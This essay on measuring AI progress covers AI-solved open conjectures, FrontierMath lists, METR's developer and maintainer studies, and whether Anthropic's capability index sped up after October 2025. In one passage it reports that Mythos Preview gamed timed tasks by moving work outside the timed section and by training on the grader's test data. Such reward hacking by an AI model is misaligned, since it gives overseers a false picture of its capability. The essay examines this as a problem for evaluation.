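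The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, from 2009, implies that a quantum computer answering a yes-or-no question about random data cannot, for most inputs, use exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer. Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026) reports that the startup Physical Superintelligence ran an unreleased Anthropic model in its own research system and had a full proof on the third day. The proof checker Lean cannot confirm that the statement it checked is the intended conjecture, so a human reader has to do that. Specialists have gone through this proof and understood it, according to Aaronson's *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026).

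Testing a model on open problems rules out leaked answers, but the model may still have practised on similar proofs or had help from partial results. Four Stanford researchers had proved a special case of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture in August 2026, and a model that knew their work would have had less left to prove. A problem can also stay open because few people have tried it. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) say this of many problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that AI has solved. These problems had been obscure and needed only simple changes to well-known techniques. That objection doesn't apply to the two theorems above. Some researchers had built whole research programmes around the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture.

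### Successes without a count of failures

Measuring a trend requires success rates at several dates, but announcements of solved problems rarely provide even one. Adamczewski and Bloom, building on a lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao, call these announcements "a numerator without a denominator". Developers announce successes but not failures, and often omit the number of attempts, the computing cost and the amount of human guidance. A developer that tried ten times as many problems with the same model could announce far more solutions, and a chart of those solutions would rise steeply.

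In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions to problems on which the main result had not improved for at least a decade. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, OpenAI's Noam Brown said the company had also tried other major problems without success. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had given a cost for its solutions but had not said how many other problems it had spent as much on without solving them.

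A much larger OpenAI release, in October, did include the total number of problems. Its agents solved at least 372 of about 4,000, or 9%, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). The average solution took computing power equal to about three hours of reasoning with OpenAI's public models. If each failed attempt also took three hours, the agents used the equivalent of about 32 hours of reasoning per solution.

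OpenAI did not say which problems its agents had failed to solve, so nobody else can run another model on the same list. The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture was missing from the release, and Aaronson wrote "Surely they tried it", but outsiders can't tell whether the model failed on it. Even with the full list, the 9% figure would be a single measurement. To measure a rate of improvement, OpenAI would have to run its older models on the same 4,000 problems with the same amount of computing.

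### FrontierMath: Open Problems

Epoch AI built its public list of unsolved problems, FrontierMath: Open Problems, partly so that successes could be counted against a known number of attempts (Epoch AI, *About FrontierMath*, 2026). Working mathematicians proposed the problems, and an editorial board sorted them into four tiers, from "moderately interesting" to "breakthrough". The list had 50 problems at the end of July 2026. Each solution must be a concrete object, such as a polynomial or an algorithm, that a custom program can check. Epoch AI runs leading models four times on each problem, so a model that solves only one of the 50 fails at least 196 of its 200 attempts.

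In its change log, which runs to mid-September 2026, Epoch AI credits AI with finding a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a grid of plus and minus ones in which any two rows match in exactly half their places. That credit is provisional because the solvers were three people and Claude. Epoch AI at first credited humans alone with solving another problem, about a symmetry group called M23, although one of the solvers said that nobody could clearly separate the human and AI contributions. In September, Epoch AI introduced a "human + AI" label and gave it to several problems that people would probably not have solved without AI. The number of AI solutions therefore depends partly on how Epoch AI assigns credit.

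Epoch AI has also removed two problems from the list after AI solved them, because it decided they were not notable enough. Each decision may be right, but the list will understate progress if solved problems are re-examined more strictly than unsolved ones. Epoch AI also estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution of the required kind, so even a perfect solver might finish only 30 of 50. OpenAI has bought access to the checking programs and can test its own models as often as it likes without anyone else seeing the failures.

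Epoch AI retires each solved problem and gives no percentage scores. That suits a record of discoveries but makes the list awkward for comparing models.

### The same 68 conjectures for every model

A second list is better for comparing models. FrontierMath Erdős contains 68 conjectures from the 652 unsolved problems on Bloom's website. He chose the ones he considered most difficult and interesting, and all were open in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, with one attempt, a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. The results depend heavily on how hard people try.

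| Who tried | Conditions | Solved, of 68 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 | One attempt per conjecture, $300 each | 0 for every model |
| GPT-6 Astra (pre-release) | One attempt per conjecture, $300 each | 2 (3%) |
| GPT-6 Astra (pre-release) | All of Epoch AI's attempts, over $220,000 in total | 5 (7%) |
| Anyone, with or without AI, by October 29, 2026 | No fixed conditions | 17 (25%) |

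The last figure comes from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), and many of those solutions were in OpenAI's October release. The announcements covered the solved conjectures but not the 172 failed attempts that GPT-6 Astra made on 56 of the 68 problems.

A lead of two solutions to none is small, and by itself it could easily be chance. The repeat attempts make that less likely, since GPT-6 Astra solved one of the two conjectures in all six attempts and the other in all four. But four scores of zero and one of 3% don't show how fast models are improving, because the older models would have scored zero whether they were close to solving several conjectures or nowhere near.

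The scores also depend on skill with Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an AI disproof that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result that the paper could cite. A later model could score higher by writing Lean more efficiently, without finding better arguments. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% here, while OpenAI reports that it scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, whose problems have known answers. The open problems are harder and require a formal proof, so the gap is not evidence that the 98% is inflated.

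Solutions will eventually enter training data, as happened with the method in Epoch AI's test of AI-invented training techniques. Adamczewski and Bloom suggest dropping any conjecture solved before a new model's training cutoff and comparing all the models on the rest. But this would drop every conjecture that GPT-6 Astra has solved and leave it with a recorded score of zero, which is the same selection problem described earlier for tests built from questions that current models fail.

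### METR's trials with software developers

A proof is either valid or not, but most paid work has no such check. METR therefore measured how long experienced programmers took to do their own work with and without AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and a simulated coin flip decided for each task whether they could use AI. The effect was

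S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed they had saved 20%. This is a reason for caution about people's estimates of their own productivity, including the estimates from Anthropic's staff covered in the next section.

The developers in the trial mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are now dated, and Becker and colleagues warned that the result might not hold for later models or other kinds of programming. The trial is still relevant here because models of that time already did well on coding benchmarks, but those gains had not carried over to these developers' work.

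METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the 10 developers who had taken part in the first trial, METR estimated that AI shortened tasks by 18%, with an interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer. For the 47 new developers, it estimated that AI shortened tasks by 4%, with an interval from 15% shorter to 9% longer. Taken at face value, the returning developers' result differs from the first trial's by about two standard errors, which suggests a real improvement.

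But METR considers the new data only very weak evidence of how much time AI saves. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the other six. The true saving is 20%. If the developer holds back those four tasks, the measured saving will be zero.

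This bias probably grows as models improve, because developers then hold back more tasks. The measured time saving could stay flat for years while the real one rose. METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged more people from taking part. Some developers ran several AI agents at once, so it was unclear how much time each task took.

An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), raised the estimated overall time saving from about 6% to about 20% by making deliberately generous assumptions about the missing tasks and developers. METR also thinks the true effect is larger than the raw estimate. It is considering several new study designs, including giving all developers the same fixed tasks, which would be less realistic but make results from different years much easier to compare.

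### Would maintainers accept the code?

The coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified counts a bug as fixed if the model's code passes the project's tests. In a real project, a maintainer also reads the code and decides whether to merge it. METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 AI-written fixes for 95 of its bugs, without telling them who or what wrote each one. The fixes came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

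The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes. They accepted only 68%, although the projects had merged all of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. After this adjustment, acceptance was still 24 percentage points below the benchmark score on average, and about half of the AI fixes that passed the tests would not have been merged. The maintainers rejected some for poor style and others because they broke other code or failed to solve the problem.

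The automatic tests can also reject valid solutions, as OpenAI found, but this seems to have been a small problem in METR's sample. For 27 bugs, maintainers reviewed fixes that had failed the tests, and they found an acceptable fix for only one of those bugs.

A constant gap would not affect the trend, so METR also compared the rates of improvement. Adjusted acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the benchmark score, with a standard error of 5.5 points. METR calls this weak evidence, because the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when the comparison includes only models that were the best at their release.

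The benchmark seems to have overstated usable work by a roughly constant proportion, so even the 9.6-point difference doesn't mean that it became more misleading over time. METR's figures imply that the five models passed the tests on about 56% of the bugs on average, and that this score rose by about 28 points a year. Adjusted acceptance averaged about 32% and rose by about 18 points a year, close to the 16 points expected if maintainers had accepted the same share of every model's passing fixes.

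The models had only one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer can revise the code after a review. METR suggests that better prompting might fix many of the faults. The study therefore doesn't establish a limit on what the models can do, but it is good evidence that a 60% score doesn't mean a model can finish 60% of such work unaided.

### Why the two kinds of gain differ

Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that most benchmarks use well-defined, self-contained tasks that are easy to check. At work, people may have to find out what needs doing, wait for colleagues, and argue about whether the result is good enough. A model can get much better at the part of a job that a benchmark covers while the rest takes as long as before.

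Suppose a developer has a two-hour task, with one hour of writing code and one hour of meetings and planning. An early model writes the code in 10 minutes, but the developer spends 70 minutes instructing it and correcting its mistakes. The task now takes 140 minutes, 17% longer than without AI. A later model writes no faster but makes fewer mistakes, so instructing and correcting it takes only 20 minutes. The task then takes 90 minutes, 25% less than without AI. The later model saves 50 minutes compared with the early one, but its benchmark score might be only a few points higher, especially if the test is nearly saturated.

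Suppose a task takes 90 minutes, including 10 minutes for a model to write the code. If the next model writes the code in 5 minutes, the whole task still takes 85. A benchmark of coding speed would correctly show a doubling, but the developer would save only 6% of the total time. Measuring time per task can also miss gains entirely, for example when a developer works on something else while an agent is running, or takes on projects that would not have been worth doing without AI.

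### What would count against a benchmark trend

A gap between benchmark scores and useful work at one date is therefore weak evidence against a trend. A gap that widens in proportion over several generations of models would be much stronger evidence. Suppose models go from passing the tests on 60% of bugs to passing on 80%, but maintainers would still accept the fixes for only 30%. The share of passing fixes that maintainers would accept then falls from 50% to 37.5%, and the 20-point gain has produced no more usable code.

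The reasons for rejection would help explain such a result. If more and more passing fixes failed to solve the reported problem, the models would probably be learning to satisfy the tests. If maintainers objected mainly to style, the models might be getting better at fixing bugs but not at writing code that others can maintain. In METR's data, more fixes passed the tests with Claude 3.7 Sonnet than with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing fixes that didn't work properly. The gain from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 came mostly from better code quality.

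Productivity trials could provide similar evidence if they kept the same tasks, pay and rules from year to year. A flat result over several generations of models would count against the benchmark trend only if the developers had time to learn the tools and spent much of their day on work that AI can do. Otherwise, the human parts of the job could explain the flat result. It would also be a warning sign if successive models scored ever higher on problems with known answers but, for the same budget, solved no more problems from a fixed list of open ones.

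None of the studies so far can test whether the pace changed in late 2025. All five models in METR's maintainer study came out before October 2025, and METR's two developer trials differ in pay and participants. Epoch AI's first FrontierMath Erdős scores all come from models released in 2026.

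## A full case: have Anthropic's models improved faster since October 2025?

The best-known claim that AI progress sped up in late 2025 comes from METR. In November 2026, after 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated that benchmark scores for the company's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The scores come from an index that Anthropic builds mostly from its own benchmarks, and the estimate includes models that Anthropic has not released.

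### Anthropic's version of the index

Anthropic introduced the index, called the Anthropic ECI (AECI), in April 2026 in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave only to selected partners. The index applies Epoch AI's method to most of Epoch AI's public data and Anthropic's own results. The fit covers about 300 models, mostly from the public dataset, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal.

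Only a few models and benchmarks link the public data to Anthropic's. Small errors in those links could make Claude models appear too far ahead of or behind other developers' models. Comparisons between Claude models should be affected much less, because they depend mainly on the internal benchmarks. AECI is therefore better suited to measuring how fast Anthropic's models improve than how far ahead of other developers' models they are, and its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

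Anthropic treats each setting a model is run at, such as a higher or lower level of reasoning effort, as a separate entry and keeps the one with the highest score. This could slightly favour newer models if they have more settings. Anthropic then drops every model that did not set a new record among Claude models and fits two straight lines that meet at a chosen break date.

### The bend at Claude Mythos Preview

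Anthropic tried a break at each of the three models before Mythos Preview and got slope ratios between 1.86 and 4.3. Most of that range comes from the date of the break, because a later break leaves less time to make up the same gap. Anthropic's report on the next model, Claude Opus 4.7, put the earlier trend at about 13.6 points a year and Mythos Preview about 5.8 points above it. If the faster line starts six months before Mythos Preview, it must rise an extra 11.6 points a year, and the slope ratio is (13.6 + 11.6) / 13.6, or about 1.9. If it starts two months before, it must rise an extra 34.8 points a year, and the ratio is about 3.6.

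A ratio of 4.3 is therefore no better evidence of fast progress than a ratio of 1.86, since both describe how far a single model was above the old line.

That distance was also uncertain, because Anthropic had few benchmarks hard enough to measure Mythos Preview well. The error bars come from refitting the index 100 times, each on a random 80% of the benchmarks. This shows how much a score depends on which benchmarks are included, but it can't reveal a fault that most of them share. If nearly all the benchmarks reward quick, automatically graded work, almost any random 80% of them will mostly reward it too.

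Anthropic called the choice of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty. It used the mix its staff regularly track, and acknowledged that this is itself a selection. To test the result, it removed whole families of benchmarks and groups of models, and repeated the fit as it would have looked at each earlier release. Repeating the fit is useful because the newest model always has the fewest hard tests, so every new model might look like a break in the trend at first. Anthropic described the slope ratio as relatively stable, but wrote that the size of the bend varied significantly under its stress tests. The system card gives no figures for these checks.

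### A jump or a new pace?

The next few models made the April result look more like a single jump. Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 were both on the old trend. Anthropic scored Opus 4.8 at 155.5 from only 11 benchmarks, below Mythos Preview's 158.3 on the same set. Neither model changed the slope ratio, because only record-setting models count. That rule makes sense for measuring how good Anthropic's best model is, but it also means that any number of ordinary models can follow one very high score without lowering the ratio.

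Claude Opus 5 was the first Opus model above the old trend. Anthropic did not interpret this as a further change in the rate of improvement, though it called the evidence inconclusive. In September, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reported new scores for the three leading models.

| Model | AECI in the July fit | AECI in the September fit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 161.3 (157.3 to 165.4) | 159.5 (156.3 to 165.5) |
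| Claude Opus 5 | 162.1 (158.0 to 167.3) | 160.7 (157.4 to 167.1) |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Not yet released | 162.0 (158.2 to 169.0) |

Mythos 5's score fell by almost 2 points between July and September only because Anthropic added data and refitted the index. That drop equals about seven weeks of progress at the old rate. In the September fit, Mythos 5.1 is 2.5 points above Mythos 5, which came out 12 weeks earlier. This is a rate of about 11 points a year, slightly slower than before Mythos Preview. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had probably shifted the trend line upwards once without making it steeper.

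The data fitted that conclusion but could not establish it. The interval for Mythos 5.1 is almost 11 points wide, which is more than nine months of progress at the old rate. Errors that affect all three models equally would cancel out, but three scores within 3 points of each other are still very weak evidence about a slope.

### METR's estimate and the unreleased models

METR worked with Anthropic's data from August 12 to October 29. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which quotes METR's report at length, METR received AECI and benchmark scores for internal models, sample tasks with their grading notes, records of how much computation the agents used, and about 15 staff interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The statistical estimate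 has an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 times, but METR's overall judgement is that a true figure near 1.3 or near 3 would not be surprising.

Earlier estimates were lower than METR's. According to Zvi, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, from about six weeks before METR's report, gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and the one for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7 times. METR's figure is higher because it includes data from newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these models from this year, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively.

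The result depends heavily on these models. If Anthropic had continued at 13.6 points a year after October 2025, apart from one jump of 5.8 points, it would have gained 19.4 points in the year to October 2026, about 1.4 times the old rate. A pace of 1.9 times the old rate would mean about 26 points, or 12 more than the old trend. The jump at Mythos Preview accounts for only about half of those 12 points. The rest has to come from later models, and the released ones stayed close to the old trend line raised by that jump. The calculation is rough because Anthropic refits the index so often, but it agrees with Zvi's observation that someone could argue for a single step at Mythos from the public models alone, but not after seeing the internal ones.

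After a one-time jump, the slope ratio should also shrink over time, because the same 5.8 points are spread over a longer period. With a break in October 2025, the ratio would be about 1.9 in April 2026 and 1.4 by October 2026. The estimates instead rose from at least 1.5 to 1.9 during the autumn. This rise is the best published evidence for a lasting change of pace, though the three estimates did not use the same models.

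Including unreleased models on only one side of the break can also exaggerate a speed-up. Anthropic began using an early version of Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, six weeks before it published the system card. If that version was as capable as the final one, dating the model by first use would put it about 7.4 points above the old line instead of 5.8. A fair comparison requires dating older models the same way and including any strong models that Anthropic had but didn't release in 2024 and 2025. The only earlier unreleased model that The Indian Express mentions dates from 2022. If METR dated the older models by release and the newest by the end of training, and the usual delay between the two was two months, a true ratio of about 1.6 would appear to be 1.9.

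The October 2025 date is also open to question. Anthropic's old trend line of 13.6 points a year already includes Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, so the released models don't show faster improvement until Mythos Preview in April. October could still be right, because work done in late 2025 would appear in models released months later, and METR thinks progress accelerated in late 2025. But if someone chose the date after seeing the scores, the interval from 1.5 to 2.8 is too narrow. Searching scores for a date when progress sped up often gave false alarms in Ho and colleagues' simulations.

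### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact anything in it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including much of the analysis of what might slow progress. METR's findings depended on the redacted parts, and METR was allowed to say so and to disclose that redactions had been made.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that details of what is driving the speed-up are commercially sensitive and would show others how to go faster. He also said that METR was completely free to reach its own conclusions, many of which match his.

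METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. It found that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The private version therefore seems to have made METR more confident of a speed-up. But outsiders can't recalculate the slope ratio with one of the newest models left out or with a different break date, and they can't see which benchmarks contributed most. Infobae reports that even METR's and Anthropic's own researchers are unsure how to interpret some of the data.

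Anthropic has incentives to report both fast and slow progress. Fast progress could appeal to investors in the share sale it was preparing, but a doubling of the pace because of AI would cross a threshold in its safety policy. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies, including Anthropic, give it free access to models.

### Who chose and ran the tests

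METR's result is an independent analysis of Anthropic's measurements, which makes it a weaker check than an independent measurement. Anthropic chose the benchmarks, ran the models and graded most of the results. METR could catch mistakes in the fitting, and the records of agents' spending could help show whether newer models had used more computation. But METR could not tell from this data how the same models would do on hundreds of tests that someone else had written.

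A change in set-up can affect a result as much as a new model does. On one of Anthropic's internal tasks, making a piece of code run faster, Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speed-up with the standard scaffold and a 427-fold speed-up with an experimental one. Mythos Preview, the next generation, reached 399-fold. Anthropic also found a bug that had limited how much text some models could handle at once, and reran Opus 4.6 without it. These tasks don't determine the AECI trend, but an outside reader would need to check details like these for hundreds of benchmarks.

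Cheating is another possible source of error. In the same set of tasks, Mythos Preview found two tricks that Anthropic had not seen there before. It moved work outside the timed part of a program, and it trained a forecasting model on the grader's own test data. Anthropic excluded the runs that its checks flagged, and people reviewed all the best runs. That deals with the problem for these tasks, but the system card doesn't describe the same review for every benchmark in the index.

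Anthropic's system cards don't report a separate AECI trend for benchmarks built after the models. Most of the internal tests are private, which makes accidental leaks less likely. But privacy does little to stop staff who follow the same tests every week from choosing training methods that raise those scores, even if they never train on the questions.

Some later-built tests cover recent Claude models. Opus 4.8 did much better than Opus 4.7 on the 2026 mathematics olympiad, and later Claude models improved greatly on the ARC-AGI-3 games. But those comparisons include no model from before October 2025, so they can't show whether progress has been faster since then. To test the claim, an evaluator would need to run Claude models from March 2024 onwards on one new set of tests that covers their whole range of ability.

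METR ran a few of its own tests on Mythos 5.1 over 10 working days before the model's release. It based most of its assessment on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. Mythos 5.1 generally beat public models on METR's tasks. It did especially well on a cost-limited version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, but METR thought that Anthropic might have trained it for similar tasks. It was below expert level on the two tests that needed the most judgement, which were writing up an open-ended research project and rating conceptual arguments.

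### Whether outside measures show the same change

Epoch AI's public index neither confirms nor contradicts METR's figure. Its September 2026 analysis fitted one straight line to the best reasoning models from all developers since September 2024, so it did not test for a second change in October 2025. The best models from OpenAI and Anthropic scored too closely in that data to tell apart. If Anthropic had doubled its pace while OpenAI kept its old one, Anthropic should have pulled ahead or caught up from behind. It may have caught up, or OpenAI may have sped up too. A more direct check would fit the two lines to Claude models' public scores alone, but it could not include Models 2 to 4, which provide much of the evidence for distinguishing a single jump from a lasting speed-up.

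METR's time horizons suggest faster progress but are too imprecise to confirm it. The estimate rose by 1.3 doublings from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, which came out less than three months later. At one doubling every four months, that rise would normally take about five months. But METR's uncertainty interval for Opus 4.5 alone spans more than three doublings. The timing also differs from AECI, on which Opus 4.6 still fit the old trend.

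Artificial Analysis revised its Intelligence Index in October 2026, so the index would show a break whether or not the models' pace of improvement had changed. It could be a useful check only if Artificial Analysis scored Claude models from before October 2025 on the same version as current models.

The evidence that Mythos Preview was a real advance is stronger. It did much better than the trend on the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity tasks, and it was the first model to complete one of several private simulations of attacks on computer networks. In another outside test, it rediscovered four of the five main insights in an unpublished machine-learning project, compared with two for Opus 4.6. The outside partner estimated that an experienced engineer would need between several days and a week to find the four that Mythos Preview found. These tests are narrow, and the machine-learning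 task was unusually easy to check, but Anthropic did not write them, so the jump is unlikely to have come only from faults in its internal benchmarks.

Revenue is a measure that doesn't depend on benchmarks. Todd (2026) calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. The total would speed up even if each company kept growing at the same rate, because Anthropic had been growing about 10-fold a year and OpenAI three- to four-fold, so Anthropic became a larger part of it. Revenue also depends on prices, competition and how quickly customers adopt a product. These figures therefore don't clearly show that Anthropic's own pace changed.

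### Rival explanations of the rise

The case for a real and lasting speed-up rests mainly on Models 2 to 4. One model could score above the trend by luck, but luck is a less likely explanation when three more models also raise the estimate. Outside tests support the first step, at Mythos Preview, as does private evidence that METR saw. Unreleased Anthropic models have also proved conjectures that had been open for decades, including VP ≠ VNP. These proofs make a large gain in ability more believable, although no record of earlier models' attempts shows how quickly the gain came.

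A single jump is consistent with nearly all the public evidence. On this view, Anthropic made one unusually good advance, and later models inherited it while the underlying pace stayed the same. Every model released after Mythos Preview was either on the old trend or about as far above it as Mythos Preview was. Anthropic still thought this explanation likely on September 1, 2026, when it had already finished training Model 2. The single-jump explanation fits Models 2 to 4 less well, unless they contain a second one-off advance. Two such advances within a year would begin to look like a faster pace, since steady progress on an index is the sum of many separate advances.

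Recent models could also partly be catching up after a slow period, since METR acknowledges that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low. If the normal long-run pace was 20% above the March 2024 to October 2025 rate, a ratio of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6. But Anthropic describes its earlier trend as steady, and its rate of 13.6 points a year is close to the 14 points that Epoch AI found for the best reasoning models. This match is only a hint, because the two scales may have different units, but it does not suggest that Anthropic was lagging badly before October 2025.

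Heavier optimisation for tests is the hardest explanation to rule out with the published data. METR lists it first among its reasons why the estimate may be too high, because AECI measures tasks that are easy to verify. AI-assisted research might strengthen the effect. Agents can run thousands of small experiments against a clear score, so they should help most with abilities that can be scored clearly. Anthropic would then be making real progress at twice the old rate on well-specified tasks, but not on work that needs judgement.

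METR's own tests of Mythos 5.1 fit this pattern, and so does an internal Anthropic benchmark called CoBench. CoBench gives a model a snapshot of Anthropic's code, logs and messages from a past date, and asks it to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Mythos 5, which Anthropic treated as its new most capable model, scored somewhat lower than Mythos Preview had in an earlier run. Mythos 5.1 did better than Mythos 5 but slightly worse than Opus 5. Anthropic warns that the earlier run isn't directly comparable, and suggests that Mythos 5.1 may have lost marks by investigating more briefly. The results are too uneven to show any trend, including a doubling in the pace of improvement on real engineering problems.

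METR also says its figure may prove too low, because further automation of research could speed progress up again. That is more a forecast than a correction to the past year's estimate. The two reasons for a lower figure concern the measurement itself, so a true ratio somewhat below 1.9 is more likely than one above it. For the ratio to be exactly 1, the benchmarks would have to be misleading in the same direction for several models in a row, and METR's private evidence would have to be misleading too.

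### Google DeepMind's steady index

Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about its own models in October 2026. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, with no significant speed-up. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing power and its own increased investment.

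This doesn't contradict METR, since two companies can improve at different rates. It counts slightly against the idea that developers everywhere have learned to inflate their internal indexes, because Google DeepMind's index should then have bent upwards too. But that index is also a developer's own measurement, with the same weaknesses as AECI. The treatment of Gemini 4 Argon resembles Anthropic's first reading of Mythos Preview, when one model was above the line and the company attributed this to a special cause. Anthropic's later models changed that interpretation within months, and Google DeepMind's could do the same.

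### Why progress may have sped up

A speed-up could be real without AI having caused it. In April 2026, Anthropic argued that AI had not caused the bend at Mythos Preview. In interviews with Anthropic, the people behind the main advances said they had made them without significant help from the models of the time. Anthropic could not publish the details, so outsiders have to take this on trust. It also investigated early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own, and found the contributions real but smaller than they had first seemed.

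By October, METR attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI, though with great uncertainty. It thought that other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. Researchers told METR that they mostly use AI as an assistant and that it rarely makes fully independent contributions. If 80% is right, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 in the slope ratio.

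Staff surveys suggest much larger effects. In April, technical staff estimated on average that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. By October, the figure for the best internal model was about 12 times in informal Slack polls. METR considers these polls very weak evidence, because people answered quickly and speeding up individuals doesn't necessarily speed up the company by the same amount. The programmers in METR's first trial had also overestimated how much AI helped them.

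Smaller surveys have similar problems. Of 18 Anthropic employees asked about Mythos Preview, one thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three more months of scaffold work. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would drop if it discussed the question with the respondents. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) criticised an earlier staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

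Even accurate estimates of productivity would have to be converted into a pace of progress, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas at scale. Anthropic calculated in April that overall progress would double only if AI made staff about 40 times as productive, roughly ten times the fourfold gain they reported. If each doubling of productivity speeds progress up by the same factor, a fourfold gain makes progress about 1.3 times as fast, and a 12-fold gain about 1.6 times. The second figure is close to METR's estimate of AI's contribution, but it depends on an uncertain conversion and on self-reports that METR suspects were too high even in April.

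The amount of code staff produce is easier to measure. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that this implies each researcher's effective output has more than doubled, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree. By Anthropic's conversion, doubling researchers' output would speed up progress by only about 14%, so even if Kwa is right, AI need not explain most of METR's 1.9.

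The cause matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a dramatic acceleration, such as a doubling, that is probably due to AI. With METR's central figures, AI would raise the pace to about 1.7 times the old one, and at the top of METR's interval, to about 2.4 times. In an amended securities filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expects from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.
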